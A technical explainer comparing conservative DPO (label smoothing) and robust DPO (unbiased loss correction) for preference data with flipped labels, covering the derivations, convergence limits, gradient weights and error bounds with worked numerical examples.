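# Conservative DPO and robust DPO: label smoothing versus unbiased loss correction for flipped preference labels

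## Flipped preference labels and the two losses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Judges sometimes misread a question or click the wrong button, which flips the label so that it marks the worse answer as the better one. Plain DPO doesn't account for these errors, but two modified versions do. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats every label as only probably correct, while robust DPO (rDPO) corrects the loss so that the effect of the flipped labels cancels out on average. Both require the user to estimate how often labels are flipped.

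### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for the open-source training library TRL, gives an example preference pair with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue" and the rejected answer "green". A flipped label swaps the two answers and changes nothing else, so the record contains no sign of the error.

The older way of using such data, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. RLHF usually rests on a statistical assumption that DPO also takes over, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer to a prompt has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between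 the two rewards:

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give p = 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their argument starts from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before preference training, and β sets the price of leaving it. For any given reward function, the model that does best on this objective has a simple form:

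π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the best model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the same probability under the reference model, and Z is a constant for the prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Nobody can practically compute Z, since it runs over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference Z cancels. What remains is the margin:

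z = β × ( log[π(better)/π₀(better)] − log[π(worse)/π₀(worse)] )

where "better" and "worse" mean the answers as labelled. A language model together with its reference model therefore already defines a reward difference for every pair, and the Bradley–Terry probability of the label is σ(z). DPO puts the model in training in the place of π and minimises the base loss

ℓ(z) = −log σ(z)

averaged over the dataset. This is ordinary logistic regression with z as the score. At the start of training the model and the reference model are identical, so z = 0 for every pair, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693.

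A higher β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model for the same set of preferences. At β = 0.1, the default in TRL, a margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 between the two log-ratios. That means the model has raised the odds of the better answer over the worse one by a factor of e^10, roughly 22,000, compared with the reference model. Spread over an answer of 200 tokens (word fragments), this is a shift of about 5% per token. At β = 0.5, a gap of 2 is enough, and the odds need to rise only about sevenfold.

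The loss also determines how strongly each pair affects the model's update. Rafailov and colleagues derived the gradient and found that each pair has a weight of σ(−z), which is large when the model currently orders the pair against its label. Their experiments suggested that this weighting matters, because the model could degenerate without it. But the weighting also makes flipped labels troublesome. If a model has correctly learned to prefer one answer with a margin of 3, a correct label on that pair has a weight of about 0.05, while a flipped label has a weight of about 0.95, twenty times as much, and moves the model in the wrong direction.

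Researchers took up DPO quickly once they had found data and settings that worked. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert dates that to about autumn 2023, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 came out. The two noise corrections were part of the same surge of work on DPO.

### Flips and close calls

The usual model of wrong labels is the simplest one available. A judge first draws a label, preferring A with probability p. Then, with probability ρ, something reverses that label before it enters the dataset, independently of the prompt, the answers and every other label. The probability ρ is the true flip rate. The recorded label favours A in two cases: the first draw favoured A and survived, or the first draw favoured B and got reversed. Adding the two gives the probability q that the recorded label favours A:

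q = (1−ρ)p + ρ(1−p) = ρ + (1−2ρ)p

The idea comes from classification. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, trace it to Angluin and Laird, who proposed it in 1988 as random classification noise. The model requires ρ to be below 1/2 because at ρ = 1/2 the term with p vanishes, q is 1/2 for every pair, and the labels carry no information. Below 1/2, the answer that judges favour before flipping is still the one that most recorded labels favour. Flips pull the probabilities towards 1/2, so with ρ = 0.2, q stays between 0.2 and 0.8 for every pair, however lopsided the real preference is.

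If two answers are about equally good, p is near 1/2, and judges will disagree even when each reports a considered opinion without error. A label that favours the less popular answer is then a minority vote, not a flip. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, make this distinction explicitly. They use "noise" to mean uncertainty added from outside to whatever uncertainty the clean labels already contain.

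The recorded labels for a single pair are not enough to distinguish flipped labels from real disagreement among judges. Suppose judges prefer A 95% of the time and the flip rate is 0.2. The recorded labels then favor A with probability q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77. A different pair on which judges prefer A 77% of the time, with no flips, also has q = 0.77, so collecting more labels on each pair would not help. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the pair, such as a flip rate that holds across the whole dataset.

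*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines mislabelling and uncertainty separately for preference data. It models mislabelling as random flips. It models uncertainty by dividing the reward difference by a number ω before applying σ, so a larger ω brings every label's chance of being right closer to 50%. On an easy pair with a reward difference of 10 and ω = 2, the recorded label is still right more than 99% of the time, because σ(5) is about 0.993. With random flips at ρ = 0.2, it is right 80% of the time, no matter how much better one answer is.

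Im and Li cite earlier work that found more than 25% noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. That figure does not translate directly to ρ = 0.25, because they give it for human feedback labelling in general, before dividing noise into its two kinds. Some of the disputed labels may be close calls. A constant ρ is also a simplification. Menon and colleagues think it reasonable to expect human annotators to make more errors on intrinsically harder cases, which would make the flip rate vary from pair to pair.

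### The conservative loss

Eric Mitchell, one of the co-authors of the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note on a personal website. The user picks an assumed flip rate ε between 0 and 1/2, which may or may not match the true ρ, and replaces the base loss with

cDPO loss = (1−ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z)

The loss puts most of its weight on the recorded label and a little on the opposite label. With ε = 0.2, the weights are 80% and 20%. This is label smoothing, which machine-learning practitioners had long used to train classifiers. *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) describes the note's reasoning as aiming for a "conservative target distribution". The model moves a fixed distance from the reference model and then stops, whereas plain DPO would keep pushing it further. This was supposed to make training steadier on noisy data.

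A second route leads to the same formula. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the probability that the model assigns to a label once flips are part of the picture. If the label as first drawn is right with probability σ(z), and a fraction ε of labels get reversed, the recorded label has probability (1−ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z). The negative logarithm of this is the exact noisy-label likelihood, the loss a statistician would write down first:

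−log[(1−ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

The smoothed cDPO loss takes logarithms before averaging. Because the logarithm is concave, this loss is an upper bound on the exact one, which averages first, and the two have different minima. Chowdhury and colleagues also point out that Wang and colleagues trained reward models for RLHF with the same smoothed loss.

### The robust loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, all then at Microsoft Research in India, introduced robust DPO at ICML 2024. They objected that neither the conservative loss nor the exact noisy-label likelihood, when averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. They wanted a loss that does.

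Finding one takes two linear equations. Call the unknown loss g. Take a pair whose clean label gives margin z. With probability 1−ε the dataset records that label and the loss is g(z). With probability ε it records the reverse, the margin changes sign and the loss is g(−z). The requirement is that these average to the clean loss, whichever way round the clean label was:

(1−ε)g(z) + εg(−z) = ℓ(z)

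(1−ε)g(−z) + εg(z) = ℓ(−z)

Multiply the first equation by 1−ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The g(−z) terms cancel, and what multiplies g(z) is (1−ε)² − ε², which equals 1−2ε. So

rDPO loss = [(1−ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1−2ε)

The robust DPO loss takes the loss for the recorded label, subtracts a small fraction of the loss for the opposite label, and scales up the result. When ε = ρ, its average over flips equals the clean DPO loss at every value of z, so it is unbiased. At ε = 0, both the robust and conservative losses reduce to plain DPO.

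The rDPO loss adapts a correction that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues published for binary classifiers at NIPS 2013, and Nagarajan Natarajan is an author of both papers. The more general 2013 version allows different flip rates for positive and negative examples. With a single rate, its formula is exactly the rDPO loss. The theory in both papers assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice the researchers tune it by cross-validation.

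### One pair, three losses

Take a pair for which the clean label is "A is better", and suppose the model currently gives A a margin of z = 1. The base loss is ℓ(1) = 0.313, and for the opposite label it is ℓ(−1) = 1.313. Set ε = 0.2. If the dataset has recorded the label correctly, the two modified losses are:

cDPO: 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513

rDPO: (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020

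The exact noisy-label likelihood gives 0.448, below the cDPO value as it must be. The negative rDPO loss looks like a mistake, since a negative log-probability can never be below zero. It is legitimate, because only the average over flips has to match the clean loss. The same calculation for a flipped label, followed by an average in which 20% of labels are flipped, shows how this works out:

| Loss | Label recorded correctly | Label flipped | Average at ρ = 0.2 |
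|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

The last entry for rDPO is the clean DPO loss, recovered from noisy labels. rDPO recovers this loss by rewarding the model more for agreeing with correct labels and penalizing it more for disagreeing with flipped ones. The difference between the two label columns is 1.667 for rDPO, 1 for plain DPO, and 0.6 for cDPO.

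In the cDPO row, the loss on a correctly recorded label is 0.513, exactly what plain DPO averages when a fifth of the labels are flipped. Smoothing by 0.2 has the effect of deliberately flipping 20% of the labels. If 20% of the dataset's labels are already flipped, cDPO adds more label noise.

Training libraries use the same setting name, label_smoothing, for both methods, which makes them look more alike than they are. In the 2024 version of Hugging Face's manual, label_smoothing is the noise probability for both methods, with a value between 0 and 0.5, and a separate switch selects the robust loss. The more recent manual describes the setting as the flip probability for robust DPO and no longer mentions cDPO. In torchtune, another training library, label_smoothing produces the conservative loss, according to the comments in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo*.

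So two engineers who agree that one label in five is wrong can set a parameter with the same name to 0.2 and train quite different models. For the pair above, plain DPO pushes the margin upwards with a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.07 for cDPO and 0.60 for rDPO. cDPO gives each label less weight because it might be wrong, while rDPO pushes harder on all of them so that the correct majority makes up for the rest. The question is which method brings the model closer to what the judges really preferred, and how much the answer depends on the amount of data and on whether 0.2 was the right number.

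## What each loss converges to with unlimited data

Suppose the user sets ε to the true flip rate ρ and judges label every pair of answers an unlimited number of times. Then rDPO converges to the judges' preferences before any labels flipped. Plain DPO converges to the recorded preferences, which are closer to an even split, and cDPO converges to preferences that are closer still. All three results follow from one property of the logistic loss.

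### Two lines with opposite slopes

Written out, the base loss is ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). Reversing the label changes the sign of the margin, and taking out a factor of e^z gives

ℓ(−z) = log(1 + e^z) = log(e^z · (1 + e^(−z))) = ℓ(z) + z

So reversing a label adds exactly the margin to the loss. Substituting this into the definitions of the two modified losses gives

cDPO loss = (1−ε)ℓ(z) + ε(ℓ(z) + z) = ℓ(z) + εz

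rDPO loss = ((1−ε)ℓ(z) − ε(ℓ(z) + z)) / (1−2ε) = ℓ(z) − (ε/(1−2ε))z

The cDPO and rDPO losses each add a linear term in the margin to the plain DPO loss, with opposite signs. At ε = 0.2, this term adds 0.2 to the loss per unit of margin under cDPO and subtracts 0.333 under rDPO. At ε = 0.4, it adds 0.4 under cDPO and subtracts 2 under rDPO.

Because the signs are opposite, it matters which formula a name refers to. *Provably Robust DPO* coined "rDPO" for the corrected loss, but *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses it for a label-smoothed loss, which is called cDPO here.

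The lines also make the gradients easy to compare. The weight that a pair carries in the update is minus the slope of its loss:

- DPO: σ(−z)
- cDPO: σ(−z) − ε
- rDPO: σ(−z) + ε/(1−2ε)

Chowdhury and colleagues state these as a lemma. Each method's adjustment is the same constant for every pair, whether or not the model currently agrees with the label. At ε = 0.2, DPO's weights lie between 0 and 1, cDPO's between −0.2 and 0.8, and rDPO's between 0.33 and 1.33. The three losses differ only by terms linear in z, so they have the same curvature at any given margin, and all three are convex in z.

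### Where one recorded label leads

When a model trains on a single pair with one recorded label and can reach any margin, plain DPO keeps increasing the margin because its weight is always positive. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so the growth slows. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) solves the idealised equation of motion and finds that the margin grows like the logarithm of training time.

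Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, criticise DPO because, if judges always prefer one answer, its ideal model gives the other a probability of zero. This happens however large β is, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect. They add that a small sample can produce the same result by chance. If 80% of judges prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and the data will then look as if judges always prefer A.

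Under cDPO the weight reaches zero when σ(−z) = ε, which happens at

z = log((1−ε)/ε)

The loss pushes the margin up when it is below that value and back down when it is above. The margin stops at 4.60 for ε = 0.01, 2.94 for ε = 0.05, 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. At each of these margins, the model's probability for the recorded label is 1−ε.

Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), also gives a finite stopping point. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. In terms of the margin z, the IPO loss on one label is proportional to (z − 1/2)², so the target is z = 1/2 for every label. *C2-DPO* (2025) rewrites IPO as a classifier with soft labels, in which the better answer counts as better with probability σ(1/2), about 0.62, and as worse with probability about 0.38. The loss is the squared difference between the model's log-odds and the log-odds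 of those soft labels. For one recorded label, IPO therefore stops at the same margin as cDPO with ε ≈ 0.38.

In cDPO the user chooses the target through ε. IPO fixes it at 1/2, so β alone determines how far the model may move from the reference model. At β = 0.1, IPO allows a log-ratio gap of 5, which raises the odds of the better answer by a factor of about 150, while cDPO with ε = 0.2 allows a gap of 13.9, a factor of about a million. Far from the target, IPO's pull grows in proportion to the distance, whereas cDPO's weight stays between −ε and 1−ε. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes a uniform target as pushing harder on hard pairs, whose true margin is below 1/2, and more weakly on easy pairs. That description fits a pair with one label. When judges label the same pair many times and disagree, the pushes in the two directions partly cancel, and IPO settles at z = q − 1/2.

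rDPO pushes a single label's margin up without limit. The weight never falls below ε/(1−2ε), which is a third at ε = 0.2, so the margin grows at a steady speed instead of slowing down. The loss has no lower bound either, because for large z, ℓ(z) is nearly zero and the remaining term, −(ε/(1−2ε))z, goes to minus infinity. Plain DPO also pushes a single label's margin towards infinity, but its loss can't fall below zero, so the loss has less room to fall as the margin grows.

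The subtraction in rDPO doesn't cause this by itself. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same correction works for IPO's squared loss. Carrying it out there gives, up to a constant,

(z − 1/(2(1−2ε)))²

Applied to IPO, the unbiased correction gives ordinary IPO with the target moved from 0.5 to 0.83 when ε = 0.2. This loss has a minimum because the squared error grows faster than the linear term the correction adds. The logistic loss in DPO flattens out where the model agrees with the label, so the linear term dominates there and the corrected loss has no minimum.

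With many labels on the same pair, rDPO's loss has a minimum exactly when the share of recorded labels favouring A is strictly between ε and 1−ε. If ε = ρ and the labels are unlimited, this holds for every pair on which judges disagreed before any labels were flipped. In an ordinary preference dataset most pairs have one label, so the share is 0 or 1, and only the parameters that pairs have in common keep the margins from growing without limit. Researchers had observed the resulting overfitting in classifiers years before rDPO existed.

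### Averaging over the flips

Now let the labels flip at rate ρ, and take a pair whose clean label gives the margin z. Plain DPO's average loss over the flips is

(1−ρ)ℓ(z) + ρℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + ρz

Random flips therefore add the same kind of linear term to the average loss as cDPO's label smoothing, and rDPO is unbiased because its own linear term cancels the one from the flips. rDPO adds −(ε/(1−2ε))z for a correct label and +(ε/(1−2ε))z for a flipped one, which averages to −(ε/(1−2ε))(1−2ρ)z over the flips. If ε = ρ, this average is −ρz, which cancels the +ρz from the flips and leaves only the clean loss ℓ(z). The cancellation doesn't depend on z, so it holds for any set of pairs and any model that computes the margins.

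In cDPO the linear term has the opposite sign from the one in robust DPO, so it adds to the effect of the flips. The expected loss is ℓ(z) + (ρ + ε(1−2ρ))z. When ρ and ε are both 0.2, the coefficient of z is 0.32, the chance that exactly one of two independent 20% flips happens. Training with cDPO on data with 20% wrong labels therefore has the same limit as training with plain DPO on data with 32% wrong labels.

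To find the limits themselves, let z be the model's margin for A over B, and let a share s of labels favour A. The average logistic loss is sℓ(z) + (1−s)ℓ(−z). Its slope is zero when sσ(−z) = (1−s)σ(z), which means σ(z) = s. With unlimited labels and ε = ρ, the three losses therefore converge to

- DPO: σ(z) = q = ρ + (1−2ρ)p
- cDPO: σ(z) = ε + (1−2ε)q
- rDPO: σ(z) = (q−ε)/(1−2ε) = p

Suppose 90% of judges prefer A and a fifth of labels flip. The recorded share is q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and plain DPO converges to a margin of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. cDPO smooths 0.74 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.644 and converges to 0.59. rDPO converges to log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, the margin that clean labels would have given. The same calculation for other pairs, with both rates again at 0.2, gives:

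| Share of judges preferring A (p) | Clean margin and rDPO | DPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 |

The DPO column can never go above 1.39, because flips keep q at or below 0.8. The ceiling for cDPO is 0.75.

cDPO can converge to the correct preference probability when the dataset stores majority verdicts instead of individual votes. If 80% of judges prefer A, every recorded label favours A, and smoothing by ε = 0.2 correctly brings the model to σ(z) = 0.8. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) presents cDPO in this way, as the leading method that uses soft labels. When the dataset stores individual votes, the recorded shares already reflect the disagreement and the flips, so cDPO counts them a second time.

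These limits are more reliable for comparing losses than for predicting the margin in a particular run. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with plain DPO at β = 0.1. The final log-ratio gap was 1041 on clean labels, 114 with 5% of labels flipped, 97 with 10% and 64 with 20%. For pairs on which judges agree completely, the formula log((1−ρ)/ρ)/β predicts no limit on clean labels, then 29, 22 and 14. The formula gets the order right, and flips do bound the margin, but the observed gaps are about four times as large as predicted. Xu and colleagues account for the difference with one constant, fitted on the clean run, and attribute it to pairs sharing parameters, so that an update for one pair moves others. The discrepancy was larger for a smoothed loss without a reference model. At ε = 0.05 the gap reached 832 against a predicted 29, although it shrank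 steadily as ε rose. Runs also stop after a limited number of steps, which is why Im and Li analyse noisy preference training without assuming convergence.

### The exact noisy-label likelihood

The loss that puts the flips inside the probability model,

−log((1−ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z))

reaches the right answer by another route. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, rewrite the probability inside the logarithm as 1/2 + (w − 1/2)m. Here w is the chance that a label reports the true preference, and m = 2σ(z) − 1 measures how far the model agrees with the label, from −1 to 1. Setting w = 1−ε for every pair gives the exact likelihood. With ε = 0.2 the model's predicted probability for any recorded label lies between 0.2 and 0.8, which is also the range of the true recorded shares.

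By Jensen's inequality, cDPO's loss is an upper bound on this loss, and the bound gets looser as the margin z grows. With ε = 0.2, the two losses are equal at z = 0 and 0.065 apart at z = 1, but at z = 4 the exact loss is 0.237 and cDPO's is 0.818. The bound is loosest on the pairs where a model should be most confident, which is why the two losses have different minima.

The exact loss is biased in Chowdhury and colleagues' sense, because its average over label flips differs from the clean DPO loss. For a clean label with z = 1 and a 20% flip rate, the average is 0.562, while the clean DPO loss is 0.313. Chowdhury and colleagues also object that the log-odds of a noisy preference differ from those of a clean one.

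Where a loss is lowest matters more to the trained model than the loss's value. The exact loss is lowest when the predicted share of recorded labels, (1−ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z), equals the actual share q. Solving for σ(z) gives (q−ε)/(1−2ε), which is p when ε = ρ, the same limit as rDPO's. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves this for flip rates that may vary from pair to pair, provided that the rates are known and none is 1/2.

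Their theorem covers less than the unbiasedness result. The proof minimises over the log-odds themselves, as if the model could set each pair's margin freely. If the model can't represent the true preferences, for instance because judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, minimising any of the losses gives only an approximation. rDPO's average loss equals the clean DPO loss everywhere, so it gives the same approximation as DPO on clean labels. Fitting the exact likelihood recovers the true preferences when the model can represent them, but may otherwise give a different approximation. Neither result guarantees the best possible language model. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the pairs come from the starting model, so even clean DPO may miss the ideal one.

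The two losses also differ in how they reach their shared limit. The gradient weight of the exact likelihood is DPO's weight multiplied by a factor:

σ(−z) × (1−2ε)σ(z) / ((1−2ε)σ(z) + ε)

With ε = 0.2, the weights on one recorded label are:

| Loss | z = −4 (model strongly against the label) | z = 0 (undecided) | z = 4 (model strongly for the label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
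| cDPO | 0.782 | 0.300 | −0.182 |
| rDPO | 1.315 | 0.833 | 0.351 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.013 |

If a model prefers A by a margin of 4, correct labels have z = 4 and flipped ones have z = −4. Under rDPO, four correct labels push the margin up by 4 × 0.351 = 1.40 and one flipped label pushes it down by 1.315. The average push is +0.018 per label, the same as DPO gives on clean labels. Under plain DPO, the one flipped label outweighs the four correct ones, and the average is −0.182. Under the exact likelihood, the flipped label has little effect, because a label at z = −4 is much more likely to be flipped than correct. The weight on a label never exceeds a third, and it peaks at about z = −0.7, where the model slightly favors the response the label rejects.

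The exact loss gives the same tiny weight to a correct label if the model is strongly wrong about the pair, so early mistakes are slow to correct. It is also not convex in z, so with shared parameters the result can depend on where training starts. The three losses built from a straight line don't have this problem when the margins depend linearly on the parameters.

### Right direction, wrong size

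Subtracting 1/2 from the limits shows what the bias leaves alone:

- DPO: q − 1/2 = (1−2ρ)(p − 1/2)
- cDPO: σ(z) − 1/2 = (1−2ε)(1−2ρ)(p − 1/2)

Both factors are positive as long as the rates are below 1/2, so if most judges preferred A before the flips, the model ends with a positive margin for A under either loss. The bias only makes that margin smaller.

The model's log-ratio gap is z/β, so halving the margin z has the same effect as doubling β, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model. For pairs that are close to a tie, 20% flips shrink DPO's margin to about 60% of its clean size, equivalent to multiplying β by 1.7. For a pair with p = 0.99, the margin drops to 29%, equivalent to multiplying β by 3.4. Lowering β can therefore undo part of the shrinkage, but no single β corrects both pairs. In IPO, one β corrects every pair exactly, because flips shrink every margin to (1−2ρ)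 of its clean value. A user who knows that ρ = 0.2 can keep the ordinary IPO loss, multiply β by 0.6 and get the clean solution. So when an experiment compares rDPO with plain DPO at the same β, DPO may have been able to match some of rDPO's advantage with a lower β.

The size of the margin still affects what the model writes, because the margin measures a change from the reference model. For the earlier pair with p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, and with β = 0.5, rDPO in the limit multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 81, DPO by 8.1 and cDPO by 3.3. If the reference model was 20 times as likely to give the worse answer, the rDPO model now gives the better answer four times as often as the worse one, while the DPO and cDPO models still give the worse answer more often. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the corresponding result for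 IPO, that a model that fits the target margin perfectly still ranks the two answers the wrong way round if the reference model prefers the worse answer by more than that margin. An accuracy test that checks only the sign of the margin, like the one Chowdhury and colleagues use, would count all three models as correct on this pair.

The model can prefer the wrong response when it can't give every pair its own margin. Each margin is a difference between two scores, so a language model's margin for B over D must equal its margin for B over C plus its margin for C over D. Margins between true Bradley–Terry rewards follow this rule, but margins shrunk by flips do not, because flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones.

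Suppose four answers to one prompt have true rewards of 5 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D. Judges compare A with D, B with C, and C with D, and a fifth of the labels flip. The judges prefer A to D 99% of the time, but flips reduce this to 80% in the dataset, so plain DPO learns a margin of 1.36 instead of 5. The margins for B over C and C over D each shrink from 2 to 0.99. Together they put B ahead of D by 1.97, and therefore ahead of A by 0.61. The model ranks every compared pair correctly but misranks A and B, which the judges never compared. cDPO also ranks B above A, with B ahead of D by 1.13 and A ahead of D by 0.74. rDPO and the exact likelihood both recover the true rewards.

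The mistake depends on which pairs the judges compare. If they compared all six pairs equally often, the fitted order would follow each answer's average share of wins. Flips shrink each average's distance from 1/2 by the same factor, so A would stay first under every loss.

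## Error bounds and the cost of removing bias

With unlimited labels and the correct flip rate, rDPO recovers the judges' preferences, while plain DPO and cDPO learn weaker ones. With finite data, however, rDPO's result varies more from one dataset to the next because it gives every label more weight. The user therefore needs to know how many pairs it takes before removing the bias outweighs the extra variation.

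### The two theorems for rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues proved one bound on the error in the model's parameters and another on the reward that its answers lose. Both are simplest for a log-linear model. Such a model describes each answer y by a fixed list of d numbers, its features φ(y), and gives the answer a probability proportional to exp(φ(y)·θ), where θ is a list of d adjustable parameters. A language model roughly fits this description if only its last layer trains. The theorems assume that

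- the user knows the true flip rate, so ε = ρ, and labels flip independently of each other;
- clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and some parameter list θ* within the allowed range reproduces the ideal model exactly;
- the features have length at most L and the parameter lists have length at most B;
- both answers in each pair come from the reference model.

The reward theorem also requires the reference model's answers to vary in every direction of the feature space. If no two answers in the data differed in politeness, for example, it would be impossible to estimate how much judges value it from any number of labels.

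Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the rDPO loss on n pairs. If the pairs cover the feature space, then with probability at least 1−δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C/(γβ(1−2ε)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

C is an unspecified constant. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function σ over the margins that the model can produce. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.018 at 4, so γ is small when the model can be very confident. The double bars denote a distance that gives more weight to features on which the paired answers differ more. This distance equals the typical (root-mean-square) error in the log-ratio gap across the training pairs, and multiplying it by β gives the typical error in the margin.

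The second theorem turns this into lost reward. If no answer's reward exceeds r_max, then

reward of the ideal model − reward of the rDPO model ≤ r_max · √(κ/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖

κ measures how widely a candidate model's answers can vary in feature space, relative to how much the reference model's answers vary in their least varied direction. It appears because the labels measure error on the reference model's answers, while the trained model is rewarded for its own. The proof first bounds the lost reward by r_max times the difference between the two models' answer probabilities. It then bounds that difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for log-linear models is roughly the square of the parameter error.

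Chowdhury and colleagues consider it reasonable for κ to be of order d, which makes the reward bound of order d/√n.

The general version of the reward bound has a second term, of order √κ·(d/n)^(1/4). Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, object that this makes rDPO's guarantee shrink only like n^(−1/4), even for linear models. Halving the error then takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with 4 times at the usual n^(−1/2) rate. The slow term comes from a padding λ that the proof adds to allow for sampling error in the feature covariance. Once the dataset is large enough for this error to fall below the smallest feature variance in any direction under the reference model, the padding is unnecessary and the n^(−1/2) rate returns.

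Zhou and colleagues also object that κ requires the reference model to cover whatever any candidate model might write, whereas their own method needs it to cover only the answers of the model used for comparison.

### Where the factor 1/(1−2ε) comes from

Let y be 1 if the recorded label favours A and 0 if it favours B. A model with margin z for A over B predicts that a share q(z) = ε + (1−2ε)σ(z) of recorded labels will favour A. Multiplying the rDPO loss by 1−2ε doesn't move its minimum, and each label then pushes the margin by exactly

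y − q(z)

Each pair pushes the margin by the recorded label minus the model's prediction for it. At the true margin, the pushes average to zero. In the earlier example with p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, 74% of labels push up by 0.26 and 26% push down by 0.74. Real datasets don't contain exactly 74% and 26%, so a random average push remains. No single push exceeds 1 in size, so with n pairs and d parameters this remainder is of order √(d/n).

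How far the random push moves the minimum depends on the loss's curvature. The rescaled loss has curvature (1−2ε)σ′(z), which is at least (1−2ε)γ, where σ′ is the slope of σ. Dividing the push by this lower bound and using β to convert margins into log-ratios gives the error bound. Label flips flatten the loss, so the same push moves its minimum further.

The variance of the loss itself can make the correction look cheaper than it is. For a pair with clean margin z, random flips give the rDPO loss a variance of

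ε(1−ε)z² / (1−2ε)²

At z = 1 and ε = 0.2, the variance of the rDPO loss from label flips is 0.44, compared with 0.16 for plain DPO and 0.06 for cDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that rescaling the rDPO loss reduces this variance to ε(1−ε)z², which stays bounded for every flip rate. But the rescaling also flattens the loss by a factor of 1−2ε, so the minimum is no easier to locate.

### How many more pairs

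Solving the reward bound for n shows how many pairs guarantee a given reward gap. The answer contains 1/(1−2ε)², so rDPO on noisy labels needs that many times the pairs that plain DPO needs on clean ones:

| Flip rate | 1/(1−2ε)² | Noisy pairs to match 10,000 clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 15,600 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 27,800 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 62,500 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 250,000 |

These figures compare upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer pairs. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) studies this question for any known kind of corruption that a linear correction can undo. Correcting the loss changes the constant in the error bound but not the rate at which the bound falls with n. By their lower bound, n labels with flip rate ρ are worth at most (1−2ρ)n clean ones. At ρ = 0.4, any method would then need at least 5 times as many labels as with clean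 data, well short of the 25 times suggested by the upper bounds.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, give a sharper lower bound for Bradley–Terry preferences. In their setting the flips are deliberate. To keep an annotator's opinion private, a procedure reverses each label at random with a known probability before anyone sees it. They train a reward model on these labels with the same correction that rDPO later used. In the notation used here, their lower bound on the squared error of any method is of order

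(d/n) · (1 + ρ²/(1−2ρ)²)

while the corrected loss achieves (d/n)/(1−2ρ)², apart from constants and γ. The two expressions never differ by more than a factor of 5, and both grow like 1/(1−2ρ)² as ρ approaches 1/2. No other loss can avoid that growth.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan also bounded the error of the exact noisy-label likelihood. Their bound holds only when the flip rate is low relative to the range of margins the model can produce, because otherwise the loss is not convex over the whole range. This restriction comes from their proof and doesn't show that the exact likelihood estimates preferences less accurately.

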